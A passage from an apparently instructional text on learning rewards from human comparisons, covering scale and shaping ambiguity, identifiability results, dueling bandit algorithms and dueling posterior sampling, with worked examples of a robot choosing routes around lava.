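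If β is unknown, so is the scale of the reward. A person with β = 2 gives the same answers as a person with β = 1 whose rewards are all twice as large. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, ignore β for this reason in most of their work, but note that the scale matters if training combines the preference data with another objective. For example, if training includes a KL penalty, doubling the learned reward without changing the penalty has the same effect as halving the penalty.

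### Order without scale

If Alice never makes a mistake, every probability is 0% or 100% (or 50% for a tie), and the formula above no longer returns a number. The robot learns the order of the trajectories but nothing directly about the distances between them.

Imagine three outcomes worth 0, 1 and x, which Alice ranks in that order from worst to best. The robot can have the outcome worth 1 for certain, or take a gamble with equal chances of 0 and x. The gamble is worth x/2 on average, so it is better if x is more than 2 and worse if x is less. Alice's ranking is the same whether x is 1.5 or 100, so the robot can't tell from the ranking whether to gamble. The robot on the rim of the lava had the same problem, but with a bad outcome in place of a good one.

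In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who sometimes errs reveals more about her reward than one who never does. How often she errs shows the size of the difference in reward between two trajectories, as it did when she picked the corner of the lawn 27 times in 100. A single answer shows only which trajectory she ranks higher. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that the biases built into the fitted model also help to recover the strength of a preference.

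*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) applies the same point to language models, proving that no algorithm working from ordinal feedback alone can always pick the model that people would most prefer. One model might give the better answer to a critical medical question but lose on less important prompts, and a record of wins does not show that the medical question matters more. The paper includes standard training on human feedback among these algorithms. Its theorem assumes that each label records order without error, so it doesn't conflict with the result that Bradley–Terry errors carry information about scale.

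Comparisons can also reveal the scale without relying on errors. Rewards add up along a trajectory, so comparing routes of different lengths can show how bad one cell is relative to another. If an error-free Alice prefers 10 dirt cells to 1 lava cell, and 1 lava cell to 12 dirt cells, then lava is between 10 and 12 times as bad as dirt. If she also prefers 21 dirt cells to 2 lava cells, and 2 lava cells to 23 dirt cells, the range narrows to between 10.5 and 11.5. How precisely comparisons can determine the scale depends on which trajectories the environment allows, and Skalse and colleagues construct an example at each extreme. In one, an agent has two actions worth 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the lower-reward action twice gives the same return as taking the higher-reward action once, and that tie fixes the ratio between their rewards. In the other, the agent earns a positive reward once and zero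 afterward, so any positive value gives the same order of trajectories.

The other way is to ask about gambles. Alice chooses between the outcome worth 1 for certain and a gamble that gives the outcome worth x with probability p and the one worth 0 otherwise. She should switch to the gamble when p passes 1/x, so if she switches at 10%, x is 10. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic construction, and it fixes the returns up to a constant and a choice of unit. It assumes that she ranks gambles by their average return.

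### The scale depends on the link function

To infer the scale from Alice's errors, the robot must know how her error rate depends on the gap in reward between two outcomes. Suppose she picks the outcome worth 1 over the outcome worth 0 in 73.1% of her answers, and picks x over 0 in 95.3%. On the logistic curve, these rates correspond to gaps of 1 and 3, so x is 3 and the robot should take the even gamble.

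*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) bases its theoretical analysis on a linear link function, under which the probability rises above one half in proportion to the gap. The two gaps are then in the ratio 23.1 to 45.3, which makes x about 1.96. The robot should now take the sure thing, even though both curves fit both percentages exactly.

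More data can sometimes show that the assumed curve is wrong. Here a comparison of x with 1 would show it, because the logistic model predicts that Alice picks x 88% of the time and the linear one predicts 72%. But with some kinds of error, her answers don't show the size of the gaps in reward. If Alice gave the wrong answer one time in ten whatever the two routes were, she would pick the better route 90% of the time in every pair, however large the gap.

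*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes a related difficulty with pooling answers from many people, which is that populations with fundamentally different preferences, in terms of welfare, can produce identical comparison data. Suppose 73% of answers favour the dirt path over the corner of the lawn. In one population that fits this data, everyone loses 1 when the robot cuts the corner and answers with ordinary Bradley–Terry noise. In another, nobody errs, and 73 people in a hundred lose 1 from the corner while the other 27 lose 10 from the dirt path. The total loss in this second population is 270 from the dirt path and 73 from the corner, so the dirt path is the worse choice even though most people prefer it. The rest of this discussion sets such cases aside and assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is true.

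### The credit assignment problem

A planner needs the reward for each step, but Alice judges whole trajectories. Even if the robot knows that a six-step route has a return of −6, the reward could be −1 at every step, or 0 at the first five steps and −6 at the last. Novoseller and colleagues define the temporal credit assignment problem as working out which states and actions along a trajectory are responsible for the person's preference. The person's answer to a comparison is often a single bit, with no explicit information about individual actions.

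Many sets of step rewards give the same returns. One family of them has a simple description. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with Φ = 0 in states where the task has ended. Then change the reward for a step from state s to state s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. Along a trajectory, the potential of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The return of a complete trajectory therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

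Suppose Alice's target is six steps away by the shortest route, γ = 1, and Φ is minus the number of steps still to go. Shaping then adds 1 for each step towards the target and subtracts 1 for each step away. A step over dirt becomes worth 0 if it leads towards the target and −2 if it leads away. The total return of every route from the start rises by 6, which gives 0, −1, −5 and −10 for Alice's four routes. These are the relative returns that the robot recovered from her answers, with the dirt path set to zero.

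Designers use shaping to guide a learner towards a goal it would otherwise take a long time to find. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Apart from rescaling the reward, it is the only kind of change with that guarantee, unless one assumes more about the environment. The paper also shows how to build potentials from distances and subgoals, and traces some well-known failures of hand-made shaping rewards to bonuses that did not come from a potential.

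Adding 1 to the reward of every step, whatever direction it leads, is a superficially similar change but is not safe. It turns Alice's true terrain weights into (0, −1, −10), which fit her answers about the four routes just as well. A robot with these weights has no reason to hurry, since extra steps on dirt do not reduce its total reward. Adding another 1 per step gives the weights (1, 0, −9), under which the robot does best by circling on the dirt for as long as it can.

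No comparison between trajectories of equal length can detect this error. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on the rewards within a clip may fail to identify a suitable reward when trajectories can differ in length. They prove the same for error-free answers and for one-step clips. In Alice's case, including routes of different lengths would reveal the error. She would pick a six-cell dirt path over an eight-cell one 88% of the time, but the weights (0, −1, −10) predict 50%.

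### What shorter clips add

Comparing clips can reveal step rewards that comparing complete trajectories does not. If a clip starts in s₀ and ends n steps later in sₙ, shaping with a potential Φ changes its return by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore changes the returns of two clips that end in different states by different amounts, so Alice's answers about them distinguish one potential from another.

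Skalse and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which a person can compare clips of any length, including an empty one. The robot could then work out the reward of every possible step from how often she prefers that step to nothing. With β = 1, she would prefer a dirt step worth −1 to nothing 27% of the time. The result depends on a very wide range of comparisons being available, and it is hard to see what an empty clip would look like to the person judging it.

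It also depends on people judging a clip only by the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit with one that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has collected the higher reward so far, but most viewers would probably prefer the second. They propose that people judge how far each clip departs from the best available behaviour, and prove that unlimited comparisons judged this way identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

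The same ambiguity exists in language models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under a KL penalty, all rewards with the same optimal policy differ only by a shaping term. If the model produces its whole response as one action, this term is constant for each prompt and cancels when people compare two responses to it. If the reward applies to separate reasoning steps, the term depends on the text so far and affects the learned reward for an unfinished answer.

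### When the ambiguity matters

Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless for a task if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in that task. For example, not knowing the constant doesn't affect the choice of route, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether the trip was worth making. For several sources of evidence, they also work out what would remain unknown about the reward even with unlimited data.

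| Unlimited evidence | What stays open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping; rewards for steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping, scale and unreachable steps, and sometimes more | Not always, if outcomes are random |
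| Choices between gambles over trajectories | Shaping, scale and unreachable steps | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a person who errs in a known way | Shaping, unreachable steps, and how a step's average reward divides among its possible results | Yes |

For complete trajectories, the potential must have the same value in every possible starting state, because Alice might compare runs that began in different states. Under that condition, the first row is exact, meaning that Bradley–Terry comparisons determine everything about the reward except the potential.

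The last column changes when the robot moves to a new environment. Potential shaping remains harmless there, because it preserves the optimal policies of every MDP with the same discount factor, but the open question in the last row does not remain harmless. Suppose a step along the rim of the lava has a reward of −1 if the robot stays on the dirt and −11 if it slips, which happens one time in ten. The average reward is −2, and a demonstrator's behaviour depends only on that average. Rewards of −2 for both outcomes, or of −4 for staying and +16 for slipping, would produce the same demonstrations. If rain raises the chance of slipping to one half, the average becomes −6, −2 or +6, depending on which pair of rewards the robot has learned.

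Skalse and colleagues prove that this error can be arbitrarily large. If the probabilities change, then for any average we choose, some reward fits the old demonstrations perfectly and gives that average in the new environment. Comparisons of trajectories avoid the problem because Alice can see whether the robot slipped, so her answers about a run in which it slipped and one in which it didn't reveal the gap of 10. Demonstrations also avoid it if the reward depends only on the current state and action, and not on the next state.

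Neither kind of evidence helps determine the reward for states that the robot could not reach before. The learned reward for those states depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the learning method. Adding a different kind of feedback from the same environment seldom helps, because most kinds leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments instead, which is consistent with Alice's case, where a second training map resolved the lava weight.

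### Comparisons that never show lava

Suppose Alice compares routes on the original training map instead of writing a reward. One route has 6 dirt cells, and the other has 2 dirt and 2 grass cells. The candidate rewards are still a = (−1, −3, 0), b = (−1, −3, −10) and c = (−1, −1, 0). If she picks the dirt route once, their posterior probabilities are 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, the same as in the IRL approximation, because a demonstrator would have chosen between the same two routes.

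As her answers accumulate, c drops out, because it predicts that she will pick the dirt route 12% of the time and she picks it 88% of the time. But a and b make the same prediction for every answer, so they end at a probability of one half each, and more answers would not change this. The prediction depends on w·(φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂)), and the difference in features between the two routes is (4, −2, 0), so the lava weight is multiplied by zero. The same happened in the written reward, because there too the behaviour Alice was choosing between never involved lava. Showing her routes that cross lava would help only if they crossed different numbers of lava cells, since the difference is still zero if both cross one.

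On the test map, the lava route and the detour now both have an average return of exactly −8. The lava route was half a point ahead under the written reward, so all those comparisons have only made the robot indifferent between the two routes.

A robot that fits a single set of weights does worse. The data don't constrain its lava weight, so the usual penalty on large weights sets it to zero, the value Alice wrote by mistake. One comparison of the two routes on the test map would be more informative than the whole million. If Alice picks the detour, the probability of b rises from 50% to 99.3%.

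## Dueling bandits: learning the best option from pairwise choices

A learner that can choose its own comparisons needs a rule for choosing them. The dueling bandit problem is the simplest setting for studying such rules. It consists of a list of options and a person who picks between two of them at a time, with no states or trajectories.

### Two options in every round

Bandit problems are named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner plays one of several machines each round and sees how much it pays. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner instead picks two options each round and sees only which one wins. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) introduced the problem for search engines. An engine can mix the results of two ranking formulas into one list, and the user's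 clicks show which formula's results they prefer, though not by how much. In this original version, the learner searches a continuous space of formulas. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) introduced the version with a fixed list of K options.

An option's margin over its opponent is its chance of winning minus one half. The regret of a round is the average of the best option's margins over the two options shown, though some papers use the sum. Both options count because the person experiences both. The search user reads results from both formulas, and Alice's robot drives both routes. Yue and colleagues also define weak regret, which counts only the better of the two options.

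Comparing the best option with itself has zero regret but gives no information, because any option has an even chance of beating itself. In an ordinary bandit problem, choosing the best option still improves the estimate of its reward. In a duel, gaining useful information almost always adds regret, so the learner has to decide when it has enough information to stop exploring.

The learner can't treat each pair as a single choice in an ordinary bandit problem, with a reward whenever the first option wins. Saha (2021) points out in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* that an ordinary bandit algorithm would then settle on the best option paired with the worst, since the first option wins most often in that pair. Alice's robot, for example, would keep comparing the dirt path with the lava route.

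Regret measured in win probabilities also barely distinguishes bad options from worse ones. Comparing the dirt path with the full lawn has a regret of 0.247, and comparing it with the lava route has a regret of 0.250. Measured in returns, the regrets are 2.5 and 5. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that the two measures agree up to a constant factor when neither the feature vectors nor the weight vector is longer than 1, but Alice's routes are far outside that range.

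### Three meanings of "best"

If every option has a return and the person follows the Bradley–Terry model, the best option is the one with the highest return. Without those assumptions, "best" can mean several things. Suppose 51% of people rank option A first and the other 49% rank it last, while 95% of people prefer B to C. A majority prefers A to each of the other options, but B has the higher average win rate against the other two, at 72% compared with 51% for A.

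| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 95% | 72% |
| C | 49% | 5% | – | 27% |

The Condorcet winner is the option that beats every other option more than half the time, which here is A. The Borda winner is the option with the highest average win rate against the other options, which here is B.

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) argue for the Condorcet winner in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*. They reason that if users would choose A over B, it doesn't matter how the two do against C. They add that finding the Borda winner needs no special method, since a learner can give each option random opponents and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on the results. In this example, the case for A is weaker than it sounds because nearly half the people rank A last.

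Another weakness of the Borda winner is that it depends on what else is on the list. If the list contained 44 identical copies of B, each copy would win only half its duels against the other copies, so its average would fall just below 51% and A would become the Borda winner. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, consider this a serious problem when the options are policies, because a large set of policies may contain many that behave identically.

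No Bradley–Terry reward fits the table. If A beats B 51% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, the model implies that A beats C about 95% of the time, but the actual rate is only 51%. If we fit a reward anyway, with equally many comparisons of each pair, it ranks the options by their total wins. It puts B first and predicts that B beats A 65% of the time, although people slightly prefer A. Fitting a reward therefore selects the Borda winner, even if nobody decided that this was the right goal.

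### Preference cycles

Sometimes no Condorcet winner exists. Suppose three people share Alice's robot and rank three routes from best to worst:

- Alice: path, lawn, detour
- Ben: lawn, detour, path
- Carla: detour, path, lawn

If each question goes to one of these people at random, the path beats the lawn, the lawn beats the detour, and the detour beats the path, each two times in three. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. A single reward can't represent this cycle under any link function that favours the higher return, because the path would need a higher return than the lawn, the lawn a higher return than the detour, and the detour a higher return than the path. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three routes the same return and predicts 50% for every pair.

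Dudík and colleagues propose the von Neumann winner, a random mixture of options that wins at least half the time against each individual option. Such a mixture always exists. Here it picks each route with probability one third. Against the path, for example, its chance of winning is one half if the path is drawn, one third if the lawn is drawn and two thirds if the detour is drawn, which averages to one half.

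The proof that such a mixture exists uses game theory. Suppose two players each secretly choose an option, and the player whose option loses the duel pays the other 1. The game is the same for both players, so neither can have an advantage. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player therefore has a mixture that at least breaks even on average against anything the opponent chooses, as the definition requires. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only von Neumann winner is the mixture that always plays that option.

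Cycles also occur in practice. Zoghi and colleagues took 64 features used to rank web pages, treated each as a ranking formula, and estimated how often it would beat each of the others. The chance that a subset of the 64 had a consistent order from best to worst fell rapidly as the subsets got larger. But at every subset size, more than 97% of subsets had a Condorcet winner. This is possible because a cycle among the other options doesn't stop one option from beating them all. These results come from simulated clicks on one dataset, so they may not apply to people comparing robot routes.

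### Relative upper confidence bound

Interleaved Filter, Yue and colleagues' first method for K options, keeps one candidate and compares it with each remaining option in turn. It drops options that clearly lose and replaces the candidate when another option clearly beats it. Its expected regret over T rounds is of order K log T/Δ, where Δ is the best option's margin over the second best. Ruling out an option with margin Δ takes about log T/Δ² comparisons, each adding about Δ to the regret, and there are K − 1 options to rule out. No method can improve on this order in general.

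However, the analysis requires strong assumptions. One is strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, A's margin over C is at least as large as each of the other two margins. The table above violates this, since A's margin over C is 1 percentage point and B's margin over C is 45. Interleaved Filter also requires T to be known in advance.

Relative upper confidence bound (RUCB), the method of Zoghi and colleagues, needs neither assumption. It requires only that a Condorcet winner exists. In round t it does the following:

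1. For each pair, it computes an optimistic estimate of the chance that option i beats option j. This is i's observed win rate plus a bonus of √(α ln t/n), where n is the number of times the pair has met and α is a setting above one half. An option's chance against itself is fixed at one half.
2. It lists the options whose optimistic chance is at least one half against every opponent and picks one of them at random as champion. If the list is empty, it picks any option at random.
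3. It picks as challenger the option with the highest optimistic chance of beating the champion.
4. It compares the two and records the winner.

Suppose each pair in the A, B and C example has been compared 100 times. A has won 48 times against B and 52 times against C, and B has won 95 times against C. With α = 0.51, the bonus after these 300 rounds is 17 percentage points.

| Optimistic chance of | Against A | Against B | Against C | Possible champion? |
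|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65% | 69% | Yes |
| B | 69% | 50% | 112% | Yes |
| C | 65% | 22% | 50% | No |

Whether RUCB picks A or B as champion, the other is the strongest challenger, so it compares A with B next, however decisively B has beaten C. B remains a possible champion until the bonus for the A-B pair falls below about 1 percentage point, which takes around 60,000 comparisons. Each adds only 0.005 to regret measured by win probability, because B is nearly as good as A. Once the optimistic chances of both B and C against A are below one half, RUCB compares A with itself, which adds no regret. The bonus for unused pairs keeps rising slowly with ln t, so RUCB still checks them occasionally.

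Zoghi and colleagues prove that RUCB's regret grows no faster than log t, with a bound that holds at every round and sums a term for every pair of options. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) gives RUCB's regret as order K log T, which matches the lower bound in both K and T. In tests with 16, 32 and 64 ranking formulas and simulated users, RUCB eventually accumulated a fifth to a tenth of the regret of Condorcet SAVAGE, the strongest earlier method. If preferences form a cycle, though, every option eventually fails the champion test, and RUCB keeps picking champions at random.

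RUCB achieves low regret by ignoring bad options, so it learns little about how bad they are. A robot that used it to choose among Alice's four routes would soon stop driving through the lava, but its few comparisons would reveal little about the size of the lava penalty, which the robot may need to know on another map.

### Self-Sparring

Posterior sampling is another way to balance learning and performance. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2017) use it in their Self-Sparring method, described in *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms*. The method counts each option's wins S and losses F and uses them to form a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution over the option's plausible win rates. The distribution starts flat and narrows as the counts grow.

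Suppose A has 5 wins and 5 losses, B has 9 and 3, and C has 2 and 8. To choose the first option, Self-Sparring draws one plausible win rate for each, perhaps 0.61 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.30 for C, and picks the highest, A. To choose the second, it draws again, perhaps 0.44, 0.75 and 0.21, and picks B. If A wins the duel, A moves to 6 wins and 5 losses, and B to 9 wins and 4 losses. A learning rate can make each result count for more or less than one. If both draws pick the same option, that option gains one win and one loss. The method can compare more than two options at once by repeating the draw for each additional option.

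An option's win rate here depends on which opponents it has met, and these change as the method learns. Early opponents are close to random, so win rates start near the averages that define the Borda winner. As the method picks the best option more often, each option's win rate approaches its chance of beating the best option, which is one half for the best option itself and less for the others.

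Sui and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best option with regret of order K ln T/Δ. This guarantee is asymptotic, so it applies only after an unspecified number of rounds that depends on the problem. It also assumes "approximate linearity", which means that if A beats B and B beats C, A's margin over C must exceed B's margin over C by at least a fixed positive fraction γ of A's margin over B. The A, B and C example fails this condition because A's margin over C is smaller than B's. Self-Sparring's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the example, although RUCB's does.

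Alice's four routes satisfy the condition, as any Bradley–Terry preferences with bounded returns do, but only with a γ of about 0.0003 or less. The dirt path and the corner of the lawn both beat the lava route almost every time, so their margins over it are nearly equal. Both comparisons fall on the flat part of the logistic curve, which also makes κ large.

In simulations with 16 options, Self-Sparring performed about as well as the best existing methods for two-way duels. A related method, Double Thompson Sampling, had slightly lower average regret, but the results varied too much between runs to tell which of the two was better. Self-Sparring's advantage was clearer when it compared four options at once.

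### Options with features

Keeping a separate record for every pair becomes impractical when there are many options, since 1,000 routes form 499,500 pairs. If each option has a list of features, a comparison between two options also provides evidence about all the others. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model with a linear score w·x, where x is an option's features and w is an unknown list of d weights.

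The learner incurs regret on both options but gets information only about the difference in their features. In the contextual version, the set of options changes from round to round while the weights stay the same. If Alice's robot faces a new map every morning, it has new routes to choose from, but d is still 3, and a comparison of dirt with grass on Monday is still useful on Tuesday.

Saha's simpler algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair, starts with some random comparisons and then repeats three steps:

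1. It fits the weights ŵ to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. It keeps every option that could still be the best. An option x stays if, for every other option y, the estimated gap ŵ·(x − y) plus an allowance for uncertainty is above zero.
3. It compares the two remaining options whose difference is most uncertain.

The algorithm measures uncertainty using the matrix V = Σ(x − y)(x − y)ᵀ, summed over past comparisons. The uncertainty of a difference z is √(zᵀV⁻¹z), which is small if earlier pairs differed in similar ways. If the algorithm had compared only one pair, n times, the uncertainty of that pair's difference would be 1/√n.

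The regret of this algorithm is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. A second algorithm, which works in stages and drops options as its estimates sharpen, achieves √(dT), up to logarithmic factors that depend partly on the number of options. Saha also proves that no algorithm can do better than order √(dT) in general. The √(dT) bound grows faster than the log T of the earlier methods, but it holds however small the gap Δ between the best two options is, while the earlier bounds become useless as Δ shrinks. With either algorithm, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on average regret per round, ignoring logarithmic factors.

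Both upper bounds contain κ as a factor, and the better one also requires an initial phase of random comparisons whose length grows with κ⁴. Saha limits the size of the features and weights, which keeps κ below about 57. Even then, with d = 3 and 95% confidence, the formula gives an initial phase of more than a billion comparisons. This number reflects how loose the proof is more than how many comparisons the algorithm needs, but it is consistent with Saha's finding that the simpler algorithm often works better in practice.

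The initial phase also requires random pairs of options to differ in every feature direction. If no route crosses lava, no pair differs in lava count, and the formula gives an infinitely long initial phase, even though the robot doesn't need the lava weight to choose among those routes. *Logistic Bandits with $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{dT})$ Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) removes this kind of requirement for logistic bandits, a closely related problem with yes-or-no feedback.

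In *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022) extend the √(dT) result to other link functions. Their algorithm adds random noise to each option's estimated score, with more noise where the estimate is less certain, and picks the option with the highest noisy score first. The second option is the one with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the first. They also prove lower bounds on weak regret, which counts only the better option in each pair. The lower bound has the same order, √(dT), when feature vectors have length at most 1, and rises to d√T when each feature can separately range from −1 to 1. Using weak regret therefore doesn't make the problem easier in general.

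Showing more options at once may not help much. Saha proves that the lower bound on regret stays at √(dT) when the person picks a single winner from a larger set. With linear features, standard posterior sampling has higher worst-case regret than necessary. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) takes a version that corrects this for ordinary bandits and adapts it to duels.

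### When the options are policies

A robot chooses policies, and each policy can produce different trajectories. Dudík and colleagues treat every policy as one option in a very large dueling bandit problem. Even a robot with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies that fix one action per state, so regret proportional to the number of options would be too large to be useful. The regret of their methods grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. However, a policy in their setting makes a single choice based on the context, whereas a policy in a Markov decision process makes a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance.

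Because of this randomness, the policy that wins most comparisons can differ from the policy with the highest average return. In the earlier lava example, the route along the rim has six cells and a one in ten chance of a slip, while the detour is two cells longer. Alice compares one trajectory from each policy.

| Reward for lava, relative to dirt | Average return, rim | Average return, detour | Rim's win rate |
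|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lower | −7 | −8 | 79% |
| 30 lower | −9 | −8 | 79% |

When the robot doesn't slip, the rim trajectory is better by 2 and wins 88% of the time. When it slips, the rim trajectory almost always loses, and the loss counts the same however bad the lava is. A learner that only counts wins between policies, such as RUCB, would choose the rim in both cases, even though the detour is better in the second.

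Pacchiano and colleagues instead define the preference between two policies by applying the link function to the difference in their average returns, so the policy with the higher average return is always preferred. The rim then has a 73% chance of winning in the first case and 27% in the second. But Alice compares trajectories, so her answers still follow the 79%. The learner therefore has to fit the weights to her comparisons and use those weights to work out each policy's average return. If it doesn't already know how likely each outcome is, it must learn those probabilities too, which is why the dueling posterior sampling of Novoseller and colleagues adds a model of the environment to Self-Sparring.

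Randomness also helps the learner in one way. Running the best policy against itself still incurs no regret, but the two trajectories may now differ. If the best policy follows the rim, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of the two runs slips, in which case Alice's answer provides some evidence about lava.

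## Choosing which trajectories to compare: posterior sampling and optimism

In a Markov decision process, the robot picks two policies, runs them, and shows Alice the resulting trajectories to judge. It can't pick the trajectories directly. To choose the policies well, it needs to know where each action leads and what reward each step brings, but early in learning it knows little about either.

Posterior sampling draws one possible version of the problem at random from the robot's current beliefs, then plans as if that version were true. Optimism plans as if every uncertain option were as good as the evidence allows. Both send the robot towards terrain it knows little about, whereas worst-case planning in inverse reward design keeps it away.

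### Dueling posterior sampling

Novoseller and colleagues describe a trajectory by how often it visits each combination of state and action. With S states and A actions, there are d = SA counts, and the weight on each count is the reward for taking that action in that state. Their method, dueling posterior sampling (DPS), maintains probability distributions over the dynamics and over the rewards.

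The dynamics are easier to learn than the rewards because the robot sees where each action leads. For each state and action, DPS keeps a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a tally of outcomes. Suppose the tally for a step along the lava's rim starts with one imaginary slip and one imaginary safe step. If the robot then slips once in ten tries, its average estimate of the chance of slipping is 2/12, or about 17%. For the rewards, DPS keeps a normal distribution over the d weights, and its only evidence about them is Alice's answers about whole trajectories.

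Each round has four steps:

1. DPS draws one set of transition probabilities and one set of rewards from its beliefs. It then finds the best policy for that imagined problem by value iteration, which works backwards from the last step.
2. It makes a second, independent draw and plans a second policy in the same way.
3. It runs each policy once and asks the person which trajectory is better.
4. It adds both trajectories to the tallies and uses the answer to update its beliefs about the rewards.

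The idea of drawing the two policies independently comes from Self-Sparring. In each draw, a policy's chance of being picked equals the probability, under current beliefs, that it is the best. The two draws often give different policies when the beliefs are vague, but tend to give the same one as the beliefs sharpen.

### One update by hand

The analysis of DPS uses the linear link function. Let x be the second trajectory's visit counts minus the first's, and r the vector of rewards. The person prefers the second trajectory with probability ½ + r·x. DPS records the answer as y = +½ if the person picks the second trajectory and −½ if they pick the first, so the average value of y is exactly r·x. Learning the rewards is then an ordinary linear regression of y on x:

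M = λI + Σ x xᵀ, r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ y x,

where I is the identity matrix and λ, which is at least 1, keeps the estimates small when data are scarce. DPS draws its rewards from a normal distribution with mean r̂ and covariance β²M⁻¹. The factor β sets how widely the draws spread, and has nothing to do with the β of earlier formulas.

Suppose the robot knows only that rewards depend on terrain, so that it has three weights to learn. It starts with λ = 1 and β = 1. It first compares the corner of the lawn, with counts (5, 1, 0), with the dirt path, (6, 0, 0). Alice picks the dirt path, which gives x = (1, −1, 0) and y = ½. The top left of M is now

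[2, −1; −1, 2], with inverse ⅓ × [2, 1; 1, 2],

and the lava entry is still 1. Multiplying the inverse by yx = (½, −½, 0) gives r̂ = (0.167, −0.167, 0). The answer has raised the estimate for dirt and lowered the one for grass by the same amount, because the routes differ by one cell of each. This is how the regression assigns credit: after a first answer, each estimate moves in proportion to the difference in counts.

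Next the robot compares the lava route, (5, 0, 1), with the dirt path, and Alice again picks the dirt path.

| Answers so far | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Chance that a draw ranks lava above dirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Dirt path over corner | 0.167 | −0.167 | 0 | 45% |
| Dirt path over lava as well | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 32% |

Grass and lava now have the same estimate, since one answer about each can't show that one is worse. More answers would separate the estimates, but not by enough. If Alice's answers follow the logistic curve, she picks the dirt path over the corner 73% of the time and over the lava nearly always. With enough answers, a linear fit would put the lava gap at about 2.2 times the grass gap, but the true lava gap is 10 times as large as the grass gap.

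The last column of the table also matters in practice, because a robot that draws a high reward for lava may drive into it to test that reward. The convergence proof depends on this kind of exploration. Novoseller and colleagues show that DPS visits every state and action infinitely often, although it visits the bad ones more and more rarely. If the lava were real, Alice would want the robot to learn in a simulator.

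### The information ratio and the regret rate

In each round the robot gives up some performance and gains some information. The information ratio, which Novoseller and colleagues adapt from earlier work on posterior sampling, compares the two:

Γ = (expected shortfall in this round)² / (information gained about which policy is best).

The shortfall is how much better the second policy's average label y would have been if that policy had been optimal. Under the linear link, the average label equals the difference in return, so the shortfall is the regret.

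If Γ is limited, the robot must learn something from every round in which it falls short. In a problem with 6 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per trajectory, Γ is at most SA/2 = 6 once the robot knows the dynamics, so a round with a shortfall of 0.1 must provide at least 0.1²/6 ≈ 0.0017 units of information. There are at most A^(Sh) policies that fix an action for each state and time step, where h is the number of steps, so identifying the best one takes at most Sh log A ≈ 42 units. The robot can therefore have at most about 25,000 rounds with a shortfall of 0.1 or more.

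In general, regret over N rounds is at most the square root of the product of the largest Γ, the total information and N. Substituting SA/2 for the largest Γ and Sh log A for the total information, and writing T for the Nh steps that the policy takes, gives S√(AT log A/2). This bound applies to one policy whose opponents come from a fixed distribution. In DPS the opponents change as it learns, but both policies converge to the best one, so the same rate holds for each in the limit. Doubling it for the two policies gives the published rate, S√(2AT log A).

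That was, as far as Novoseller and colleagues knew, the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. It rests on several conditions:

- The return is the sum of a fixed reward for each state and action, and the size of the reward vector has a known limit.
- The person's answers follow the linear link function.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The rate is asymptotic, because the limit on Γ holds only once the estimated dynamics have converged.

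The guarantee also concerns Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over problems drawn from the prior. If the prior gives almost no probability to a terrain as bad as lava, a large loss on that terrain barely affects the average.

The guarantee could have held for every round if the dynamics were known and one policy's distribution stayed fixed. Novoseller and colleagues consider the limit a reasonable compromise because they expect DPS to learn the dynamics much faster than the rewards.

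### How dueling posterior sampling performed

Novoseller and colleagues tested DPS on three simulated problems, with 100 runs of each method.

- RiverSwim has six states and two actions. One action leads quickly to a small reward, and only persistent use of the other leads to the large one.
- The random problems have 10 states and 5 actions, with transitions and rewards drawn afresh each time.
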